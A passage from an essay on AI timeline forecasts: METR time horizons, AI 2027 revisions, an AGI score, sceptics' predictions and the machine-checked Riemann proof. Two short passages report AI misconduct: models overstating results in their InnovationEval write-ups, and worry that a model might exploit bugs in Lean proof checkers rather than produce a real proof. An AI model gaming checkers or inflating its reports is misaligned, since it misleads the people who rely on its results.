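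A computational physicist who went through the code had more basic objections. In about 45% of Lifland's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time in months is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45

however many doublings there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, even if it starts at a nanosecond. Lifland and Jurkovic's main conceptual reason for this curve was that someone who can do a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one. They admitted that this might not be true of AI.

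The curve matters less when the target is nearer. Getting from 15 minutes, the best 80% time horizon in early 2025, to a month of work takes 9.3 doublings. That would take 42 months if every doubling took 4.5 months, or 28 months if the first took 4.5 months and each one after that was 10% shorter than the last. Lifland also pointed out that the curve has much less influence on the benchmarks-and-gaps model than on the simpler model.

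The physicist also found that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores was not used in the simulation, which relied instead on the forecasters' guesses about when AI would saturate the benchmark. A graph that the group had shared widely did not come from the model. The physicist thought nobody could validate the guesses about the gaps, because they concerned a technology that does not exist yet. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid a $500 bounty for the errors. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, and challenged their critics to produce a better forecast.

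Lifland revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared. His median for benchmarks and gaps moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns, the tendency of each improvement to require more research than the last.

Another critic argued from the history of AI that people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the original ones. The list did not include coming up with new ideas, for instance. The reply was that a superhuman coder has little need for new ideas, and that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the goal. It included the concession that people had once thought solving chess would require general intelligence.

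The critic's point is strong, and it applies directly to the last row of the list, "other gaps". In a similar list for driverless cars, closed freeway lanes and hand signals would have belonged in that row. To double the time the listed gaps need, unlisted gaps would have to take as long as all the listed ones together, and the largest allowance for them, FutureSearch's, was only a quarter of that.

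### Dates that moved in both directions

Unlike most people who make such claims, Kokotajlo and Lifland have repeatedly published new estimates and graded old ones. They have also changed the milestone. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is harder to build. A company that had one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

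| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates first moved later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

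In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, which corresponds to a delay ratio of about 1.5. By July they thought 75% was nearer, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The group was grading its own work, but it published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

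Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the best model reached only 74.5%, up from 72%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. This is some evidence against the critic of the gap list, who had also doubted that AI companies could raise enough money to keep up the pace. AI's estimated speedup of software research was behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

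Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the speed in a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the speed in the faulty graph. METR's figures for public models in early 2026 are consistent with the model's assumption. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 1.5 hours at 80%. The 80% horizon had been 15 minutes a year earlier, so it had doubled about every 4.6 months, close to the 4.5 months Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed.

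At that rate, models would go from 1.5 hours to a month of work in about 30 months, so even the first gap on the list would not close until the second half of 2028. METR thought companies' internal models could already manage tasks of three to four hours, which would bring the date forward by about five months. But it also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

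In April 2026 the forecasts became earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons, including new models and an improved version of METR's tests. Kokotajlo now assumed that time horizons doubled every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer, and no test can check his judgement of the time horizon needed.

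The group knew this was a weakness of time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates lead to a simple calculation:

1. AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, so uplift minus 1 is 1.
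2. An automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 has to reach 19.
3. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings.
4. At five months each, this takes 21 months from August 2026, until May 2028.

The starting point is very uncertain. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated that AI made them four times as fast, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An experiment by METR found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and 1.04 would push the date back to spring 2030. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. But people's own estimates have been unreliable too. In an early 2025 experiment, programmers took 19% longer when they used AI.

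Lifland's median moved at least four years closer between January and November 2026, even though the final milestone was harder. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and to its credit, the group moved its dates in both directions. But swings this large suggest that the ranges deserve more attention than the medians. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

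### Twice the speed, and a failed attempt at invention

The November forecast relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR staff spent eleven weeks that autumn examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

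The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's two explanations for the 1.4 figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an illusion, and that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

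METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation with the estimate for all developers gives 1.3. Lifland and colleagues considered 1.7 to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had seemed 10% to 30% too fast in August. The two comparisons use different measures, so actual progress had not necessarily overtaken the scenario in three months.

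The guess of 80% is the hardest part to check. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to its continuing for another year. But a good idea from human researchers can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

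In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this estimate into a date for a superhuman AI researcher. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also filtered their existing model's simulations, keeping only those in which AI sped up progress by as much as METR's figures implied. The median date in these was February 2027, and it was later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026. They all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Cotra made a similar calculation, in which compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year, but she called it naive.

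Most of the methods depend on data from the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Filtering the model is also a problem, because in August even Kokotajlo's version, the fastest, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Since a speed-up that large now seems to have happened, either the measurement is too high or the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, its few matching simulations are a doubtful guide to what comes next. The authors recognised this and considered several ways the model might be wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

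Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the test in which AI achieved only 15% of the gain from a recent human invention, bears more directly on whether AI could replace researchers. Owen describes the invention as a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Sol achieved the 15% and Fable only 2%, and their write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

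METR's estimate and Epoch's test are compatible. If AI writes the code and monitors the experiments while people supply the ideas, research can speed up a good deal even though the AI can't invent anything important alone. OpenAI's researchers described this division of labour during GPT-6 Astra's development.

A superhuman AI researcher, however, would also have to supply the ideas, and here the forecast conflicts with Epoch's result. In the median simulation that matched METR's figures, the best AI of September 2026 already had the research judgement of a median human researcher. But a median researcher might also fail to match a successful published method, and companies have stronger models than the ones Epoch tested. One round with one human invention is too little to refute the forecast. Still, the result makes 2027 look more like a serious possibility than the likely date, and it suggests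 that the most important gap after coding may be one that the 2025 list left out.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so better measurements may be slow to arrive.

### The ten-part AGI score

The second list comes from *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, in which Khoja and Hiscott reviewed GPT-5's weaknesses in October 2025. The definition of AGI they used draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities. It uses ten of them, each worth a tenth of the score:

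- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, mainly because it was better at mathematics, could accept images and sound, and had a much longer context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once).

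Khoja and Hiscott then sorted the remaining gaps by whether each would need "business-as-usual" research and engineering, a standard breakthrough, or a paradigm shift. A standard breakthrough would be about as important as the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift would be on the scale of the transformer. They thought that only one gap needed a breakthrough and that none was likely to need a paradigm shift.

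| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | What they thought it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 70.8% on a set of spatial problems, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o; people average 88.9% | Ordinary research |
| Understanding how objects behave | Best models barely beat chance at spotting physically impossible videos | Ordinary research |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Weak on visual puzzles, but 15 to 40 points better when the same puzzles were in text | Ordinary research on perception |
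| Hearing | A small start-up's voice models beat those of the largest companies | More attention from large companies |
| Speed | Slower than people at some visual, auditory and computer tasks | Ordinary research |
| Visual working memory | 59.7% on a navigation test, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o | Ordinary research |
| Avoiding invented facts | GPT-5 invented answers to over 30% of very specific questions; Claude models did so far less often | Ordinary research |
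| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

The evidence supports the judgement for most rows. On the spatial problems, for example, models gained 27 points in 15 months and needed only 18 more to match people. When a rival company already does much better on a problem, as with avoiding invented facts, a solution probably exists.

Khoja and Hiscott had much less evidence for their optimism that models would learn how objects behave. Models did barely better than guessing, so there was no trend to extend. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that this ability may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott answered that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, which is often true but could be said about any gap.

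Khoja gives even odds of a score above 95% by the end of 2028, which looks like an extrapolation of past progress. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate it would reach 95% in about September 2028.

But because the weights are equal, a model that scored zero on storing new memories could not get more than 90%, even if it were perfect at everything else. Passing 95% would require more than half the marks for continual learning, where the score had not moved. Khoja and Hiscott compared general intelligence to an engine that is arguably only as strong as its weakest part. An average can hide a weak part, so a system that scored 90% might be very capable in other ways and still forget every conversation.

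The 57% score is fourteen months old, and several newer models have surpassed the one it describes, so it is a poor guide to the systems of December 2026. More recent results on single abilities, such as computer use, cannot be converted into an AGI score. About 14 of the 38 months to Khoja's even-odds date will have passed by the end of 2026.

### Learning on the job

After training, a language model can use whatever is in its context window, including notes from earlier sessions, but its network stays the same. Khoja and Hiscott called relying on a long context window a "capability contortion" that would be impractical over weeks or months. They thought a real solution might involve lasting changes to the network.

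The obvious method is to keep training the model as it works, but networks that train on new material tend to lose some of what they learned earlier, a problem researchers described in the 1980s. A company would also have to store a different version of the network for every customer and worry about the model changing after its safety tests.

Khoja and Hiscott expected a breakthrough partly because the largest companies were now working on the problem. They quoted Dario Amodei, who said in August 2025 that many ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" might solve it, though many candidate ideas are weaker evidence than a working solution would be.

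In the same month that *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* appeared, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AGI was about a decade away, and complained of "over-predictions in the industry". His list of what agents lacked was similar to the paper's, and included continual learning, computer use and better handling of images and sound, but he expected these gaps to take much longer to fix. At Tesla he had found that once a demonstration worked 90% of the time, raising reliability to 99% took about as much work again, and so did going from there to 99.9%.

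Some of Karpathy's gaps, especially computer use, have closed faster than a decade-long timeline would suggest. The last few nines of reliability are taking longer, as Waymo's trouble with closed lanes shows, and the low 80% time horizons of software agents suggest that they are still near the beginning of that process. His argument applies best to work in which mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to notice. It has already proved too pessimistic for mathematics, because a computer can check proofs and discard the ones that fail.

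Patel had made the case about learning on the job in an essay in June 2025. He had spent many hours using language models to help with his podcast, for example by rewriting transcripts, and found that they did passable work but never improved. He argued that employees are useful mainly because they learn a company's ways, notice their own mistakes and get better with practice. He compared using language models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. Nobody would become a musician that way, however good the notes were. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

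Patel did not expect progress to be slow after that, because copies of one model could work throughout the economy and combine everything they learned, which no group of human employees can do. He and Khoja agreed that continual learning was the main missing piece and that much would follow once models had it. Their dates for it differ by about four years because Khoja expected it to take one breakthrough about as large as earlier ones, while Patel saw no obvious way to add the ability to existing models.

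The evidence since then is mixed. The models that got better at a board game with practice did so earlier than one would expect from Patel's date. But a board game has fixed rules and a clear result, while an employee has to work out from scattered comments what a good result would be. Such comments did not help Claude enough when it wrote an article for Epoch.

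## Claims that a gap would stay open

Patel thought AI might need about seven years to learn on the job as easily as a person. Other critics have gone further and named things that a whole approach to AI would never do. Dreyfus did so in 1965, and in 1995 Lenat ruled out learning common sense from word statistics. Without such claims, the record would seem to contain only overly optimistic ones.

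The five questions need some adjustment for sceptics, who predict that a gap will stay open. If the gap closes, that counts against the prediction, and it counts more heavily if the method the sceptic rejected closed it. Instead of unlisted gaps, we can look for ways round the obstacle that the sceptic overlooked. The delay ratio is of little use because most sceptics give no date. A prediction of "never" implies an infinite wait, so the ratio is zero if the gap closes and can't be calculated until then.

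### An object on a table

In early 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if he puts an object on a table and pushes the table, it is completely obvious that the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

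GPT-4 answered the question correctly when it came out in March 2023, fourteen months after the interview. The exact question is now a poor test, since transcripts of the interview contain the answer, but models also answer correctly when someone changes the object or the furniture. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but later models trained only on text, such as DeepSeek's R1, can answer such questions too, so the images weren't necessary.

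LeCun made a mistake much like Lenat's. Perhaps nobody had written down the rule about tables, but many people had written about trays, carts and moving trains, and a model can learn the rule from what they wrote.

The example supported a broader claim, which has held up better. LeCun thought text contained only a tiny part of what we know about the world, and that real intelligence would have to learn from a richer source, such as video. In October 2025 the best models still barely beat chance at spotting physically impossible videos, according to Khoja and Hiscott. When LeCun returned to the podcast in 2024 (*Yann Lecun*), he complained that machines could not learn to drive in 20 hours, or clear the table and fill the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. Household robots still can't do such chores reliably. A better example in 2022 would have been something hard to put into words, such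 as how to grip a wet plate.

However, he was wrong about the order. In the 2022 interview he put the basic physics of the world first on the list of problems to solve. He ranked whatever sets humans apart from other animals, which many people take to be language and logical reasoning, as "number 634". Machines first made far more progress on language and logic than on physics.

### Marcus's wall

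That March, Gary Marcus made a wider case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the science magazine Nautilus. He and a colleague had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus also pointed to a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game, in which a program built on hand-coded symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. He suspected that deep learning lost because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so memorising one doesn't help. He also cited research on models larger than GPT-3, which had found that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

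He concluded that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning." He wanted hybrid systems that combined neural networks with symbols, and expected deep learning to be only a tiny part of what trustworthy AI requires.

The short-term forecast was wrong. Models improved greatly at common sense and reasoning over the next few years. They also got better at games that change every time, and have recently won at Slay the Spire. But one of the largest gains in reasoning came from reinforcement learning in 2024, so Marcus was right that predicting more text would not be enough. He didn't foresee that training the same kind of network differently would improve reasoning so much.

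Marcus graded the essay himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked nearly every statement as still true or still open and called the essay "right on the money", though he would have slightly softened the title. Many of the statements described 2022 rather than predicting what would follow, which inflates his score. One mark was wrong, because he wrote that driverless cars had "still no commercial rollout" when Waymo had opened its service to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

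In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as being about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That fairly describes part of it, but Armstrong and colleagues' rule is to ignore later clarifications, and in 2022 he had also suggested that the limits were already near. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he saw "no hope of achieving robust intelligence" without first building systems with "deep understanding". That claim is even less testable, because he could always say that any robust system must have deep understanding.

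| | LeCun, 2022 | Marcus, 2022 | Marcus, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Text can't teach a model that an object moves with its table | Deep learning may be near its limits | Robust intelligence requires deep understanding first |
| Did the gap close? | Yes, by March 2023 | Reasoning largely, where answers can be checked; reliability has not | Impossible to say without a test |
| Did the rejected method close it? | Yes | Mostly, with a new form of training | Impossible to say |
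| Did the larger capability follow? | Not yet for physical tasks | No fully trustworthy AI yet | Not yet |
| What did the claimant overlook? | Text often implies facts that it doesn't state | Networks could learn from rewards for correct reasoning | The need for a test of understanding |
| Delay ratio | 0 | None, as he gave no date | None, as he gave no date |

LeCun's sentence is famous partly because it failed so quickly, so selection bias affects this table too.

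### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics once looked like a gap that might last. In 2022 LeCun listed getting machines to reason in a way that fits how neural networks learn as the second of three main challenges for machine learning. One common worry was that errors accumulate, as they can in Cyc's long chains of reasoning. If each step had a 1% chance of error and nothing caught the mistakes, a 500-step proof would be entirely right less than 1% of the time.

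Another objection was that language models only imitate what people have already written, so they should never prove anything new. When Fridman raised this with LeCun, he was unimpressed and thought it quite possible that intelligence is itself "just statistics" of a particular kind.

The gap closed in a little over two years. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

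Unlike olympiad problems, research problems don't have known solutions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz, the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten. Even so, no human mathematician could attempt that many open problems, let alone make progress on hundreds.

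Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A simple formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. Armstrong and colleagues had used the same problem in 2014 as an example of work that needs insight and can't be scheduled.

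According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, on the same day. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

These results surprised even people who work on computer proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, introduced *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a guest post on how ordinary mathematicians can now use AI to verify their papers. Buzzard suspected he would not have believed in 2024 that life in 2026 would be like this.

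A person still played a large part in the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun expects scientists to direct AI for a long time, much as an adviser directs a doctoral student. Alpöge's account fits this prediction better than OpenAI's use of single prompts does, though people still chose the problems OpenAI's prompts posed.

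### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives four questions to ask before trusting such a proof, especially one that AI wrote.

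1. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Someone might try to state Fermat's Last Theorem by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false.
2. Does the code compile? When Anthropic formalised the real Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores.
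3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in the checker?

Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, so counting all 290 as machine-checked solutions overstates the total. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

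The Riemann proof passed all four tests within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

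Using several checkers was a sensible precaution. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers that year, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had not yet seen one do so unasked. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker and a proof that the checker is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, cautions that compiler bugs could still cause trouble, so Breitner also made a version in a second programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely. The official kernel and checkers by other people gave the same answer as Claude's checker, so the verdict on Claude's proof does not rest on Claude's checker alone.

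A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but doesn't explain why in a way a person can follow. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and stopped after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Explanation is the clearest unlisted gap in this case, and it matters because many mathematicians see understanding as the main point of a proof.

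Checking also addresses the concern that errors accumulate. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries again, a model that gets 1% of steps wrong needs about 505 attempts (500 ÷ 0.99) to produce a correct 500-step proof. Real proofs can take more attempts, because a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion. Checking helps with training too, as LeCun points out, because a system can rate its own proofs.

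We can count proving theorems as a closed gap, although AI models still fail on most open problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are deeply concerned about calls to rush to formalize all of mathematics in Lean, but agree that AI is now "remarkably good at proving theorems". AI did not reach general intelligence by closing this gap or by mastering chess.

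### When a method fails but the gap closes

The claim that a particular method will never produce general intelligence is much weaker than the claim that machines will never achieve it, because the second requires every other method to fail as well. LeCun has only ever made the weaker claim. In 2026 he said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would eventually match humans in all domains, but that this would take a few conceptual breakthroughs. Marcus's slogan, which he used in *The New Yorker* in 2012 and repeated in a later presentation, was that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", which is also a criticism of a method. Concluding from either man's arguments that AGI is many decades away also requires a forecast of how long it will take to find a better method.

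Claims about a method are hard to score because the method keeps changing. LeCun says that a "pure" language model does not search for answers, and that systems which generate many candidates and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". Marcus counted it in his favour that chatbots had begun to look things up in documents, which he regarded as a symbolic technique. By these rules a sceptic can hardly be wrong, since any addition that works shows that the original method was inadequate. The fairest solution is to judge the claim against the method as it stood when the sceptic spoke. In 2022 that method was large networks trained to predict text, with some adjustment from human ratings. Such networks did need additions, as both men said, but they remained the core of the systems that followed.

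AI work in mathematics partly supports Marcus. A neural network proposes the steps, and Lean, which manipulates symbols by exact rules, checks them. This is a hybrid of the general kind he recommended. But the network is far more than a tiny part of the system, because it supplies the ideas. The olympiad models of 2025 also worked without a formal checker during the contest.

### Reliability and the sceptics' current list

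The sceptics' best prediction was that mistakes in unusual situations would persist. In 2022 Marcus described a Tesla that recognised neither a person standing in the middle of the road nor the stop sign they were holding up. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall because its cars could respond wrongly to officers directing traffic by hand. Language models have a similar weakness. LeCun calls it the long tail and says that however many questions a company trains a model on, there are always others, and on some of them a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

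A weakness can shrink without disappearing. One writer listed six unsolved problems on the way to AGI in a forum post, and holds that language models have made no progress on any of them.

| Problem | Evidence of progress | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning (breaking a task into smaller tasks) | Agents complete software tasks of about a day roughly half the time | Projects that take weeks |
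| Continual learning | Three models improved substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game | Learning a job from experience and comments |
| Learning from video | Little, judging by the test with impossible videos | Most of the problem |
| Data efficiency | Models can work out unfamiliar puzzles within one session | Training takes trillions of words, while a 13-year-old has met perhaps 100 million |
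| Generalization | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on such puzzles with software that preserved its reasoning; other models found new proofs | Models matched only 15% of the gain from a recent human invention |
| Reliability | The task length that models complete 80% of the time rose from 15 minutes to 1.5 hours in a year | At 50% success, the length is about 12 hours |

The claim of "no progress" is wrong for at least four of the six problems. It is clearly wrong for planning and generalization, and the results on reliability and continual learning also count against it. All six can still fairly be called unsolved, because none of the evidence shows a model matching people across the whole of any problem. The writer was also right to treat reliability as a separate problem, because a model can prove a famous theorem and still be too unreliable to manage a company's accounts unsupervised.

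AI has made the least progress in learning from video. LeCun blames the attempt to predict every pixel, because a video contains too many unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. He wants a network to learn a simplified description without those details and predict how that description will change. He now chairs a company, AMI Labs, so he has a commercial interest in the failure of rival methods, just as Altman has one in their success. If LeCun's method works, he will have been right about how to close the gap, but people who cited him as a reason to expect it to stay open will have been wrong.

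## What the cases share, where they differ, and what larger samples show

The table below compares the main claims since 1954 on five questions. LeCun predicted that a gap would stay open, so the third column of his row refers to the method he rejected.

| Claim | Did the named gaps close? | By the claimant's method? | Did the capability follow? | Unlisted gaps | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
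| Dostert, 1954: more words and grammar rules | Never needed to | No, programs learned from text | Yes, by about 2014 | Knowledge of the world | 12 |
| Simon, 1957–60: more heuristic search | In games | Yes, on much faster machines | Chess in 1997, but not all human work | Vague goals; arguably the combinatorial explosion | 4 for chess; at least 3.3 for all work |
| Good and Moravec, 1962–98: computing power | Yes, around 2020 | Yes, chips kept improving | No | Training, data, algorithms | 0.7 for one hardware forecast; at least 4 for Good's 1962 date |
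| Lenat, 1984: common sense | Largely, by 2023 | No, language models learned it from text | Not for Cyc | Representing beliefs, slow reasoning | At least 3.8 for Cyc; 3.5 for any machine |
| Google and carmakers, 2012–20: a few small problems | In some cities | Mostly | Limited services from 2020 | Closed lanes, hand signals, school buses | 1.6 for Brin; at least 5.5 for Musk's 2015 promise |
| LeCun, 2022: text can't teach simple physics | Yes, in 14 months | Yes | Not for physical tasks | Text implies facts it doesn't state | 0 |
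| De Freitas, 2022: scale and a list of additions | Some | Largely | Not yet | Judging one's own work | No date given |
| Musk, 2024: chips and electricity | Supply grew greatly | Yes | No | Learning on the job, consistency | At least 1.6 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: background knowledge, long thinking, computer use | All have narrowed | Largely | Not yet, due by the end of 2027 | Judging one's own work | At least 0.7 |
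| The two gap lists of 2025 | Narrowing | Too early to say | Not yet | Perhaps research ideas | Most dates lie ahead |

### Real gaps and misjudged work

In most cases, the systems that eventually succeeded had what the claimant said was missing. Programs did need common sense, and neural networks did need far more computing power. Machine translation is the clearest exception, since the programs that finally translated well had no handwritten grammar. Continual learning may be another exception if agents can manage with written notes, as Brockman thinks they can.

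Naming a real gap deserves only modest credit, though. Anyone who watched programs fail in 1984 could see that they lacked common sense. It was much harder to judge how much work it would take to give them common sense, and whether other obstacles remained.

A method other than the one the claimant backed often overcame the obstacle, but mainly in the older cases. Handwritten rules failed at translation and common sense, and systems that learned from text succeeded at both decades later. Since about 2020 most claimants have backed large neural networks, which have produced most of the progress, with some new kinds of training. This is the most important difference between the older and newer claims, and a good reason to take the newer ones more seriously. But a method can keep improving at one task for decades without leading to general intelligence, as search did at chess.

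We can judge whether unlisted gaps caused most of the delay by looking at what happened after the named gap closed. Computers reached Moravec's figure, and companies obtained the chips that Musk said they needed, but general intelligence did not follow, so something else must account for the rest of the wait. Translation also needed knowledge of the world, and driverless cars still need solutions to rare events that no promise mentioned. In the other two cases whose dates have passed, the named gap itself was much harder to close than expected. Chess took 40 years instead of 10, and common sense took 39 instead of 11.

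The cases favour unlisted gaps four to two, but the sample consists of claims that are famous partly because they failed. The count also depends on how we describe the gaps. If we describe Lenat's gap as a shortage of handwritten facts, he closed it with about the effort he had estimated, and every later difficulty counts as an unlisted gap.

None of the large capabilities in the table arrived on time. Narrower forecasts did better. The supercomputer Moravec predicted came early, and making computers cheaper mostly took steady, incremental work. OpenAI announced its research intern on schedule, but by its own definition of an intern.

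The lower ratios for recent claims don't show that forecasters have improved. Musk's April 2024 claim about the end of 2025 can't have a ratio above 1.6 by the end of 2026, however wrong it is, whereas the ratios for Simon's claims have had almost seventy years to grow.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

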